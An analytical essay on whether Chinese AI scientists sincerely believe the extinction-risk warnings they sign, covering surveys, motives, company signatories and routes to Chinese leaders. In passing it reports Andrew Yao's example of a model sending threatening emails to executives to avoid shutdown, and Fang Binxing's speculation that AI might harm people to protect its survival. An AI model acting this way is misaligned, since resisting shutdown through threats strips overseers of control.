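Governments are almost certain to miss that deadline. By early December 2026 they had announced no international agreement with red lines and a means of enforcing them. The campaign's organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would define them more clearly in July. Under their plan, either a UN resolution would invite negotiations by the end of the year or a group of willing states would start them. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would only have been starting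 treaty talks at the deadline.

The campaign made some progress. Its organisers met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. The same six concerns came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This agreement is encouraging, but people who attend workshops on red lines are more likely than most to support them.

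The organisers also list China's premier, Li Qiang, and US vice president Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, though this is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris. President Trump came somewhat closer to such support on 20 November 2026, when he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's record of their meeting is short and adds little detail.

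### Have the scientists answered the 2026 calls to slow down?

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. They were especially worried about AI designing its own successors faster than people could understand or control. A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

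In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the petition, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington in the essay not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) covers the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile response.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue do not seem to have answered either call publicly. Their silence is weak evidence of what they think. The petition was for company employees and addressed the American government, so Chinese professors could not sign it. They could hardly have supported Amodei's essay, because agreeing with him about the danger would have looked like agreeing that America should deny China chips.

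Chinese readers could still follow the debate. The Chinese edition of *Fortune* covered the petition in *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* (Nolan, 2026). In September, Guangming Online republished a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. An AI governance centre at Fudan University concluded that the public and the industry had received Anthropic's call for a global pause less warmly than the company expected.

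The scientists' statements from earlier in the year show how far each might have gone. According to MIRI, Zeng said at Senator Sanders's event in April that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do it. Anyone who believes that should think the prohibition's scientific condition is unmet.

At the same event, Xue said the real competition was over who could develop the most capable and safest systems, Tsinghua I-AIIG reported. He suggested "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers would work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks jointly. These proposals did not require anyone to slow down, so both governments could agree to them while their companies continued to race.

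## How far do the signatures show what Chinese AI experts believe?

The signatures are good evidence that a small group of senior Chinese scientists takes extreme AI risks seriously. Several of them raised those risks in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, years before there was any international statement to sign. But nobody has surveyed a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers, so the signatures are poor evidence of what the others think. Many prominent researchers, including some who signed the warnings, doubt that today's kind of model will lead to general intelligence.

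### Four explanations for a signature

The simplest explanation for the signatures is that the signatories are worried. Another is that they want international standing, since signing puts a professor's name next to those of Hinton and Bengio. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats this as plausible for some Chinese experts, especially those whose interest in safety is recent and limited. More suspicious observers think Beijing approves the warnings to persuade foreigners that China is being careful. Some experts also have a commercial motive, because companies that test and protect AI systems win customers when people are afraid.

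These explanations predict different behaviour. A worried scientist should warn people at home as well as abroad, should have started before the subject became fashionable, and should do some work to reduce the danger. Someone who mainly wants status would probably have started in 2023 or later, once invitations began to arrive. If the warnings are meant for foreigners, they should be missing or weaker in Chinese. Someone selling a product should dwell on dangers it can fix, such as fraud and hacking, and has less reason to talk about extinction.

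People can have several of these motives at once, of course. A scientist who enjoys the attention may still be frightened.

### What they said at home, and when

The idea that these warnings are a show for foreigners fits the evidence worst. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws on speeches and articles by Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo that are mostly in Chinese. Many come from events in China with no foreigners in the audience and no publicity in English. They would have been ineffective as propaganda aimed at the West, and their main effect would have been to worry Chinese readers.

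Some of the warnings were aimed at officials. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, wrote two articles in late 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department. He raised the risk in them that AGI could lead to human extinction, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Zhang HongJiang also made his remark about extinction and safety budgets in a Chinese discussion, which ChinaTalk translated. In June 2025 Andrew Yao told a Chinese science news site about the "existential risks" of large models. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) recounts his example of a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

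A weaker version of the theory is harder to dismiss, namely that officials may let scientists talk about extinction partly because it makes China look responsible abroad. Even if that is partly why the scientists are allowed to speak, they could still believe what they say.

The dates also suggest that the senior figures, at least, did not sign simply to gain standing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Sheehan found that Yao began mentioning the subject in public talks around 2020. In the same year Fang Binxing, a network security scientist in Guangzhou, wrote that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves (translated in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

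None of this shows whether latecomers such as Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance believe what they signed. It is still reasonable to guess that they signed because they wanted to appear alongside respected peers.

### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang has the longest record of the three. In his 2015 article he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpassed the human brain, and he listed self-improvement among its advantages. He hoped such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

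In 2021 he, Gao Wen and five colleagues published a paper on technical defences against the dangers of AGI. They saw three sources of danger: people cannot interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" may be uncontrollable. They thought that if AI reached an intelligence explosion, rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

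Their remedies were much less clear. They suggested using evolutionary algorithms to give machines human values, then conceded that this would be extremely difficult and that only a whole-brain simulation could do it. The paper is good evidence of early concern, but it suggests that other specialists had not yet criticized that concern much.

Huang has consistently expected AGI around 2045, which makes it easier to reconcile his support for the 2023 pause letter with his later preference for strengthening defences over limiting AI's capabilities. Someone with that forecast can welcome a six-month pause as a chance to build defences and still see no need for lasting limits. He also wants AGI to be developed. He has described its core mission as being the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation, and hopes it will help people deal with climate change.

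Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. But BAAI, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. His worry seems genuine, but it has not been strong enough to change how BAAI spends its money.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou's public interest in safety, by contrast, is recent, though he says he has thought about AGI since 2016. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later ran AI at the online retailer JD.com. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, in his first public appearance as head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, he argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

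His main idea, which he calls the "AI-45° Law", is that safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, progress would follow a 45-degree line. A developer below the line is making systems more powerful faster than it is learning to control them.

The graph is easy to remember but hard to use, because safety has no scale comparable to the test scores that measure capability, however imperfectly. A company can therefore place itself anywhere on the line. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph shortly before Zhou's speech and may have influenced him.

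Zhou's laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of AI safety researchers in China, and has done much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The salaries and computing time it spends on this work are stronger evidence of his priorities than his speeches are, even though his late start and possibly borrowed graph are what one would expect from someone seeking status. Not all of the work matches his slogans. He describes the laboratory's SafeWork project as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but the training of its SafeWork-R1 model does not obviously differ from the usual methods.

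Counting only signatures would miss Zhou, who is not on the IDAIS list for Shanghai but has probably done more for safety research than most of the people who signed.

### Zhang Bo and the market for safety

Zhang Bo is the best test of the commercial explanation. He helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978 and is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. In 2022 he stressed deepfake fraud and biased algorithms and dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons. He also recommended rigorous evaluation, advice from which RealAI could profit.

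But Zhang's advice also follows from a technical view he often sets out, which divides AI into generations. Early systems followed hand-written rules and were rigid. Today's systems learn from data and are more capable, but people cannot fully control or explain them. He wants a new generation that combines knowledge with data to fix those faults.

His post may influence which dangers he mentions most often, but it does not explain his whole position, because some of his opinions would not help a company sell its products. He believes that truly intelligent machines cannot be completely obedient, and that people must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". He has also said that "if the intelligence of machines surpasses ours, we will lose control over them", a danger against which a company can sell little protection. He was not among the mainland signatories at Oxford or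 Beijing, so he gained no standing from those two statements.

Most signatories are professors with no obvious product to sell. They may still have a milder interest of the same kind, because public concern about safety can bring grants and new institutes to those who study it.

### Do the signatories' institutions do safety research?

Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before its May 2024 report, up from six a month in the preceding seven months. It identified 11 main research groups, each led by someone who had been a senior author on at least three such papers. They included Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and groups at Tsinghua and Fudan.

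There was less evidence of safety research at the companies. ByteDance had a team among the 11, but researchers based in the United States did the relevant work, so it is weak evidence of the beliefs behind Li Hang's signature in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said he was working on "superalignment", meaning ways to keep AI aligned with human values when it is more capable than people, but Zhipu had not published any research on it by then. Sheehan also found in 2024 that leading Chinese AI companies published little safety work compared with American ones.

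### How limits on speech affect signing and silence

Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party in public, and a prominent one may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable room to speak about their own fields when the leadership has not settled on a view. For most of the period since 2023, human extinction from AI seems to have been one of the subjects on which the leadership had no settled view.

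Some worries about AI are easier to voice in China than others. Officials promote AI as a source of economic growth and may be silencing pessimists, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). After crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention online, censors removed posts about them. State media compared fears for taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. A professor who warns about a future superintelligence may be safer than someone who complains about a particular company's car, because the distant danger doesn't embarrass officials.

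The limits also change quickly. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that in September 2026 China dismissed American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering". jacquesthibs describes a warning two months later in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that AI might threaten human survival.

A signature therefore shows at least that the signatory thought the text was permissible. When official opinion is optimistic, a warning carries some risk, which makes it more believable. If *Qiushi*'s language becomes standard, warnings will carry less risk, and a scientist who first speaks of extinction in 2027 will give weaker evidence of private belief than Yao did in 2023.

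Silence is even harder to interpret, because a scientist who says nothing may be cautious or indifferent, or may not have been invited to comment. But people who think the danger is exaggerated have had little political reason to hide it, since their view suits the government's enthusiasm for AI. Fear of the authorities is therefore more likely to have kept worried experts quiet than sceptical ones, though nobody knows how many have stayed quiet for that reason.

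### What the surveys found

The most relevant survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), is also one of the oldest. It collected 1,032 valid responses between 18 May and 14 July 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. About 29% of respondents, roughly 300 people, were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other jobs.

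One question was "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence. Overall, 68% said yes, although AI professionals were less convinced than others. 77% said people should develop strong AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% thought that strong AI posed existential risks and that people should develop it anyway.

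The survey included 63 distinguished researchers, such as fellows of China's main computing and AI societies. The published percentages for this group correspond to 44 of 61 seeing an existential risk and 49 of 62 wanting strong AI, so at least 30 must have held both views. Experts who accept the risk therefore don't necessarily want to stop, and Huang's own position is similar. Only three of the 62 thought autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030.

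These figures do not show how many Chinese AI researchers would sign an extinction statement. Zeng's team posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it with contacts on WeChat, so people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Zeng was well known for speaking about AI risk, and Huang helped to reach other organisations. The question also did not cover how large respondents thought the risk was.

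This survey's published findings are about strong AI, which most respondents wanted. Fu misleadingly cites the survey as evidence that most Chinese experts view the development of large language models negatively.

Zeng's two centres, CLAI and CAIEG, ran a survey about the pause letter in April 2023 but did not ask directly how likely extinction was. Fears of human extinction appeared only in the written comments. The percentages for people working on large models are consistent with a group of just 70. More than a quarter of that group supported some kind of pause. Among all respondents, 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society. Opponents' reasons for rejecting the pause included that large models were overrated and that the call for a pause was "just a show".

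Later polls did not survey researchers. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. A month earlier, 63% of respondents to a poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, thought further AI development might lead to loss of control. The poll did not explain what "loss of control" meant, and over two-thirds of respondents were under 35.

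Collections of quotations can't show how common concern about existential risk is among Chinese AI researchers. Wasil and Durgin judged that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars was concerned, but they had deliberately searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks. A good survey would sample researchers who recently published Chinese AI papers, promise them anonymity, and ask for a probability and a date. Until someone does that, any claim about what most Chinese AI researchers believe is a guess.

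### The doubters

Gao Wen's statements show how an expert can accept the warning without considering it urgent. He co-wrote the 2021 paper and raised extinction in Party newspapers in 2023, but in July 2024 he told the Shanghai conference that AGI was a distant possibility. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are consistent. The 2021 paper described what would happen if an intelligence explosion occurred, and someone can think that outcome catastrophic and still expect it to be decades away. At the conference, he disagreed with Yao and Zhou about how soon research had to change.

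Other senior researchers think the field is on the wrong path. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected their objections:

- Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's work on large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He says the models have no cognitive architecture and cannot reason causally or mathematically.
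- Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, complains that the field has no clear understanding of what intelligence is. He doubts that the method behind ChatGPT can produce it.
- Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says that large models need too much data and computing power, reason weakly, and do not know when they are wrong.

Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, makes a related complaint about hype, saying that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. In the essay *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu calls the AGI race a struggle to control the narrative even more than a technological competition.

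Some of these objections have become less convincing, especially the one about mathematics, which AI is now very good at. The broader claim persists. *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race*, a Caixin commentary from May 2026, argued that the "brute-force era" of ever-larger data centres was reaching its limits. This described the year poorly, since models were improving rapidly.

Scientists can doubt large language models and still endorse the warnings. At least four of the ten scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote have signed one: Zhang Ya-Qin, Huang, Zeng and Tang Jie. Zhang Ya-Qin thinks large models waste computing power and don't truly understand the physical world. Zeng is building a system modelled on the brain's signalling. They expect general intelligence to come from a different or combined method, and such a system could be just as hard to control. Zhu himself raised loss of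 control with delegates to China's top political advisory body, and wants to give machines a "heart" so that they share human values.

Few prominent Chinese scientists seem to have publicly rejected extinction warnings outright, but quiet disbelief may be much more common. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China described raising the idea of an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo and finding that people thought it impossible or years away. Other participants familiar with Chinese AI research also reported widespread scepticism, though the sample was too small to measure how common it was.

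### Which companies' staff have signed

Three leading Chinese developers of large models have had staff among the signatories.

| Company | Signatory | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng, chief executive | IDAIS Beijing; Statement on Superintelligence |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie, co-founder | IDAIS Venice |
| Zhipu | The company itself | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| ByteDance | Li Hang, head of research | IDAIS Beijing, in a personal capacity |
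| ByteDance | Zhang Hongyi, researcher | Statement on AI Risk |
| StepFun | Zhu Yibo, co-founder | IDAIS Shanghai |

Only Zhipu has signed as a company. Tian Tian of RealAI signed twice, but RealAI is not a leading model developer. No known signatory of an IDAIS statement works for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Moonshot.

Some of the absent companies have discussed AI safety publicly. Alibaba and Tencent published reports on frontier AI risks in December 2023 and January 2024, and Tencent's had a full chapter on aligning models with human values. DeepSeek described such alignment as its ultimate objective when it released its V2 model in 2024, but did not report testing the model on any safety benchmark. In 2023 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, criticised the rush to build large models for a reason other than safety, calling their repeated development a tremendous waste of resources.

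The absence of Chinese AI companies is only weak evidence that their leaders disagree with the warnings. Sheehan points out that Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate, and that academics fill the government's advisory bodies. The IDAIS organisers may also have invited few company leaders. The professor in the interview study gave a more ordinary explanation, that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money."

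This may be changing. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming. By November 2026, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies had come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, their leaders could sincerely worry about misuse or faulty products without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

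Chinese AI experts are interested in AI that improves itself. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea". In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report on how to achieve it, as CNA reported in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). According to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026), Tang Jie considers self-improvement a critical route to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. His chief executive had signed the Beijing red line on self-improvement.

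## By what routes can a scientist's warning reach Chinese leaders?

Some of the Chinese signatories have direct access to senior officials. Andrew Yao received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping and met a Politburo member in July 2025. Xue Lan advises the State Council and has lectured the Politburo three times, though never on AI. The two professors who have lectured the Politburo on AI are not listed as signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. Officials rarely publish the advice they receive, so it is much easier to show that a scientist met a leader than that the meeting influenced the leader.

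### How an idea becomes a rule

Many foreign observers assume that Xi makes every important decision. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that this was not true of the country's first AI rules. He started with the finished regulations and traced their provisions back to the people who had shaped them. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Something changes in the world, such as a new technology or business model, and creates a problem.
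2. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand the problem and which solutions are off limits.
3. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about what to do.
4. Ministries turn some of these ideas into drafts, compete over them and issue the rules.

Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. One example is the rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app. The process began in 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were deciding what users read. The Party's Central Committee called for measures in December 2020, and the Cyberspace Administration issued a draft in August 2021 and the final rules that December. By then academics and journalists had documented how algorithms pushed food-delivery riders into dangerous working conditions, and their concern led to protections for workers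 in the rules.

On this model, a scientist's idea needs support from a ministry and must not contradict anything Xi has said, but the scientist doesn't have to persuade Xi personally. In 2018 Xi called for AI that is safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. A warning about loss of control fits easily under "controllable", but a demand to slow down fits much less well, because Sheehan lists world leadership in AI among the main goals behind the regulations.

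The model may be slightly out of date. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the Politburo and Central Committee had begun to want a more direct role in governing AI because they now saw it as a question of national power. If so, persuading one ministry is no longer enough.

Warnings can also change on the way up. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September 2026 the minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A state security ministry will naturally pick out the dangers that concern it. Xi himself may be less worried about AI's threat to the regime. The Politburo studied control of the internet in November 2025, and according to an introduction to the English translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session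 of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi sees AI as helping the Party's control online more than threatening it.

Some scholars present the scientists' concerns as a national security issue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes an essay that Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, published in a journal run by *People's Daily*. Lu argued that existential risk from AI belonged on the national security agenda. In a talk at Alibaba two months later, he named Yao and Hinton as scientists who had voiced such concerns. Yao's warning can therefore reach security officials through people who have never signed a statement with him.

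### Which signatories have which route

| Route | Signatories who have it | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry advisory committee | Xue Lan, Zeng Yi | Seats on the science ministry's AI governance committee |
| State Council adviser | Xue Lan | The post, but not the advice |
| Internal reports to leaders | Unknown | No known report on extinction risk |
| Technical standards | Wei Kai, Hu Naying | Jobs at CAICT, which helps to write them |
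| Personal standing | Andrew Yao | Xi's letter of June 2024 |
| Private meetings | Andrew Yao | A meeting with a Politburo member in July 2025 |
| Politburo lectures | Xue Lan | Three lectures, none on AI |

Xue's committee issued eight principles for AI in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. But the science ministry did not co-sign the Cyberspace Administration's binding rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, so their committee seats gave Xue and Zeng a say mainly in statements of principle. The ministry has sometimes had wider influence, as when it drafted a policy on the ethics of science and technology that the Central Committee and State Council issued in March 2022. That policy listed AI as one of three areas of special concern.

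Xue's State Council post brings him closer to the centre of government, and Sheehan includes him among the notable scholars in China's debates on AI rules. Nobody outside the government knows what he tells the State Council about losing control of AI. In public he has called for both safety and patience with new applications, and he may well do the same in private, so his access does not necessarily mean that he presses the warning he signed.

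Fu Ying presumably has contacts from her years as a vice minister, but that is an inference from her career. Any claim that advice reaches the government through CnAISDA is also an inference.

### Internal reports and technical standards

Chinese universities, academies and state media send leaders confidential reports, known as *neican* (内参, "internal reference"). A leader who thinks a report is important may write a comment on it, called a *pishi* (批示), and officials below then have to respond. A one-sentence comment from the premier can set several ministries to work. This may be the most effective route open to a professor, but it is the hardest to study. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences can both send such reports. No signatory's report on extinction risk, or leader's comment on one, seems to have become public.

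People who write technical standards can help decide which dangers a developer has to test for, without the Politburo considering the question. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, but Sheehan found that its experts have also worked closely with the Cyberspace Administration on AI governance. Wei Kai and Hu Naying therefore work where a concern could become a technical requirement. Their superior, Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, shares at least part of that concern. In July 2025 he warned publicly that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Concordia AI reported.

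People inside the system also raise such risks themselves. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry wrote that AI could help people design biological weapons. One of them, Xu Ye, had helped draft several of the government's five-year plans. When a similar concern appears in policy, it is harder to credit the signatories, because the ministry may have heard it from people like Xu.

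### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

Xi's letter was a reply to one from Yao about his twenty years of teaching and research in China. Yao had also expressed his determination to contribute to national rejuvenation, according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). Xi praised Yao's patriotism and achievements, and said he hoped Yao would find new ways to train talented people, encourage work across disciplines and help China become self-reliant in science and technology.

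The full Chinese text, dated 11 June 2024, is only a few sentences long and does not mention AI. It is evidence that Xi values Yao as a teacher and a patriot, but not that he shares Yao's fears.

The letter could still help Yao's warnings indirectly, because an official who might ignore an alarmed professor has good reason to be polite to one Xi has just praised in public. Yao made his remark about humanity being eliminated at a state-backed conference 23 days after the date of the letter, so he evidently didn't think the honour required him to be quiet. Sheehan told Colville that Yao was among the computer scientists the government listened to most, but that people had to infer from circumstantial evidence whether his message was reaching the top.

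### The meeting with Chen Jining

The best-documented meeting between a signatory and a top leader took place in Shanghai in July 2025, around the time of the fourth IDAIS session. Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, met Hinton and Yao, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Chen said Shanghai was coordinating development with safety, and the visitors agreed that progress must be balanced with safety. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control.

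Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the same extreme risks in private as in his public speeches. That seems right, since he had talked about little else all week, though the official accounts of the two meetings don't specify the risks discussed. Chen may have been easy for Yao to approach, because Chen was president of Tsinghua from 2012 to 2015, when Yao already ran an institute there.

This is stronger evidence of access than the organisers' report on the 2024 Beijing meeting, which named no officials. But a courtesy meeting with famous foreigners is also good publicity for a city trying to become a centre of AI, and Chen's published remarks were general enough for almost any visitor from the industry.

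The World AI Conference gives scientists weaker contact with leaders. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2024 and 2025, and Xi attended in person in July 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*). Signatories have often spoken there, but a leader who gives an opening speech doesn't necessarily stay for the panels.

### How a Politburo study session works

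About every six weeks, the Politburo spends roughly two hours on one subject. An outside expert usually lectures and makes suggestions, the members discuss them, and Xi gives a speech. State media publish a summary of the speech but not of the lecture.

An anonymous article for ChinaTalk describes how the sessions are prepared. Party staff choose the expert and work with him to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three rehearsals. The sessions therefore mostly broadcast views the leader already holds. They matter because lower officials study the summaries for instructions. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its policy on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

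The lecture itself is probably a poor chance to change Xi's mind. The months before it may be a better one, because Party staff have to learn the subject from somebody, and the lecturer is the obvious person to ask.

*People's Daily* lists 16 Politburo study sessions between October 2022 and October 2024. At four of these, Politburo members spoke to one another without an outside lecturer. Besides professors, the lecturers at the other sessions included university leaders, a Party personnel official and an officer from the military's Joint Staff Department.

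Xue gave his lectures to the Politburo in 2003, 2011 and 2019, on science policy, emerging industries and emergency management, according to the Tsinghua SDG Institute, which he helps to run. The lectures show that the Party's leaders have long trusted him. But he gave the most recent one more than three years before he signed any statement on AI, so the lectures are not evidence that he has warned the Politburo about AI.

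### Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025

Gao Wen, who was already on the advisory committee for the national AI plan, gave the first lecture on AI on 31 October 2018. The summary of Xi's speech in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) is almost entirely about growth, technology and public services. Near the end, Xi called for analysing and preventing potential risks, and for research on legal, ethical and social issues.

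Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the second lecture on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He wanted faster work on laws and ethical rules, and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Most of the speech, though, was about chips, software, data, talent and industrial use.

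Concordia AI pointed out that the leadership had never called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that top-level documents had rarely been so specific about safety measures. In a forum that DigiChina ran the following week, specialists disagreed about what this meant. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xi had not mentioned large language models, AGI or superintelligence, and Zheng did not work in the areas that were booming. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought Xi had put more emphasis on China's existing position on safety without changing its direction.

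Scott Singer saw the IDAIS scientists' influence in Xi's use of the phrase "global public good", which he argued Xi had borrowed from international texts such as the Venice statement. Xue had also led the drafting of a July 2024 Chinese report with that phrase in its title. ChinaTalk's author objected that Xi had called AI itself an "international" public good, in a passage about sharing its benefits with poorer countries. Xue and the Venice signatories had applied the phrase to AI *safety*. The objection is convincing, so the phrase is weak evidence of influence.

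The call for monitoring and early warning is harder to judge. ChinaTalk's author thought it echoed CnAISDA's launch document, which had proposed early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks two months earlier. But Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in the national emergency plan of February 2025. Monitoring, warning and response are also standard terms in Chinese emergency management, which officials apply to floods and epidemics. Xi's staff could therefore have written the sentence without reading an IDAIS statement. Xue may still have influenced it, since he chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms and had taught the Politburo about emergency management.

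### What Zheng's later warning implies

Three months after the session, Zheng spoke at the main forum of the World AI Conference. Most of his talk was about AI that understands goals and makes plans, but one slide dealt with safety. He said AI was showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

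This is close to the concern behind the Beijing red line on self-improvement, and Zheng voiced it soon after briefing Xi. The Politburo may have heard the same warning in April, but his later statement doesn't establish that. Concordia AI noted that Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. He could have held the view privately, formed it while preparing his lecture, or felt freer to voice it once Xi had called the risks unprecedented.

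A ChinaTalk writer was encouraged that both lecturers had been vocal about risk, and compared them to Hinton and Bengio. But Gao's paper on the dangers of AGI appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture, and Zheng's clearest warning also came after his, which weakens this argument. Zheng had earlier called AI a double-edged sword, but Chinese officials often use that phrase too. Concern about extinction probably wasn't why the Party chose either man.

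It seems to have chosen them for long service. Zheng had been president of his university, a delegate to three Party congresses and chief scientist for information technology in the state's 863 research programme. Two lectures on AI are too few to establish a rule. Still, a scientist evidently doesn't need to have signed an international warning to brief the Politburo, and a count of signatures misses some of the people leaders hear from.

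On 11 February 2026, Zhou Bowen, who is not on the Shanghai list of signatories, briefed Premier Li and two vice premiers at a State Council study session on AI. He may have explained his view that safety should keep pace with capability, but Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports only Li's remarks. Li spoke mainly about innovation and commercial use, and briefly called for better laws and ethical guidelines.

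Scientists can also reach leaders through lectures to the national legislature, which are better documented. Tan Tieniu, another computer vision specialist, lectured the legislature's Standing Committee on AI and its social impact, and DigiChina published a translation as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

### The 1986 letter that worked

Chinese scientists have changed national policy before. On 3 March 1986, four of them wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader. They were Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist who had helped build China's atomic bomb; Wang Daheng, an optics specialist; and Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, who had worked on satellites. They argued that the US Strategic Defense Initiative and Europe's Eureka programme were starting a new contest in high technology, and that China would fall behind if it did not take part.

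The letter is usually said to have reached Deng through his son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two days later Deng wrote a comment on it that called for a quick decision. In November the leadership approved a research programme with a budget of 10 billion yuan over 15 years. Its name, 863, comes from the year and month of the letter.

Some of this carries over to AI. A few eminent people with a short argument and a personal connection can bypass the ministries. Yao's standing and his meeting with Chen suggest that he could get a letter to China's top leaders. The scientists of 1986 also had a record of service to the state that made them hard to ignore.

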